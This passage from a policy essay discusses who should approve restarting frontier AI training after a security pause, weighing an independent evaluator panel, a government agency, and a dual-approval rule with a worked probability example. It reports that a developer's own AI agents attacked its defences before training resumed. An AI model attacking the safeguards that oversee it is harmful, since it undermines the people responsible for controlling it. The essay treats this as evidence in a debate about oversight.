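Developers have to supply much of this evidence, but they shouldn't judge it. OpenAI paused training for 11 days and decided for itself to restart on 1 October, after its own AI agents had attacked its defences and it had fixed the flaws they found (The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in an earlier review but had not verified OpenAI's repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Outside evaluators should repeat the most important tests and report to a panel with no ties to any developer.

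A government agency could make the final decision, as under Amodei's plan. The White House adviser David Sacks calls that plan regulatory capture, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). His objection is close to Ferguson's about moat-digging. An agency also has political interests, and it could approve a restart too early if it wanted faster development.

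The agreement could require approval from both the panel and the agency. Suppose each has an independent 20 percent chance of approving an unsafe restart and the same chance of refusing a safe one. Requiring both approvals lowers the chance of approving an unsafe restart to 4 percent but raises the chance of refusing a safe one to 36 percent. That may be a reasonable tradeoff if a refusal lasts only until the next quarterly review. It is harder to justify if developers outside the agreement are only a few months behind.
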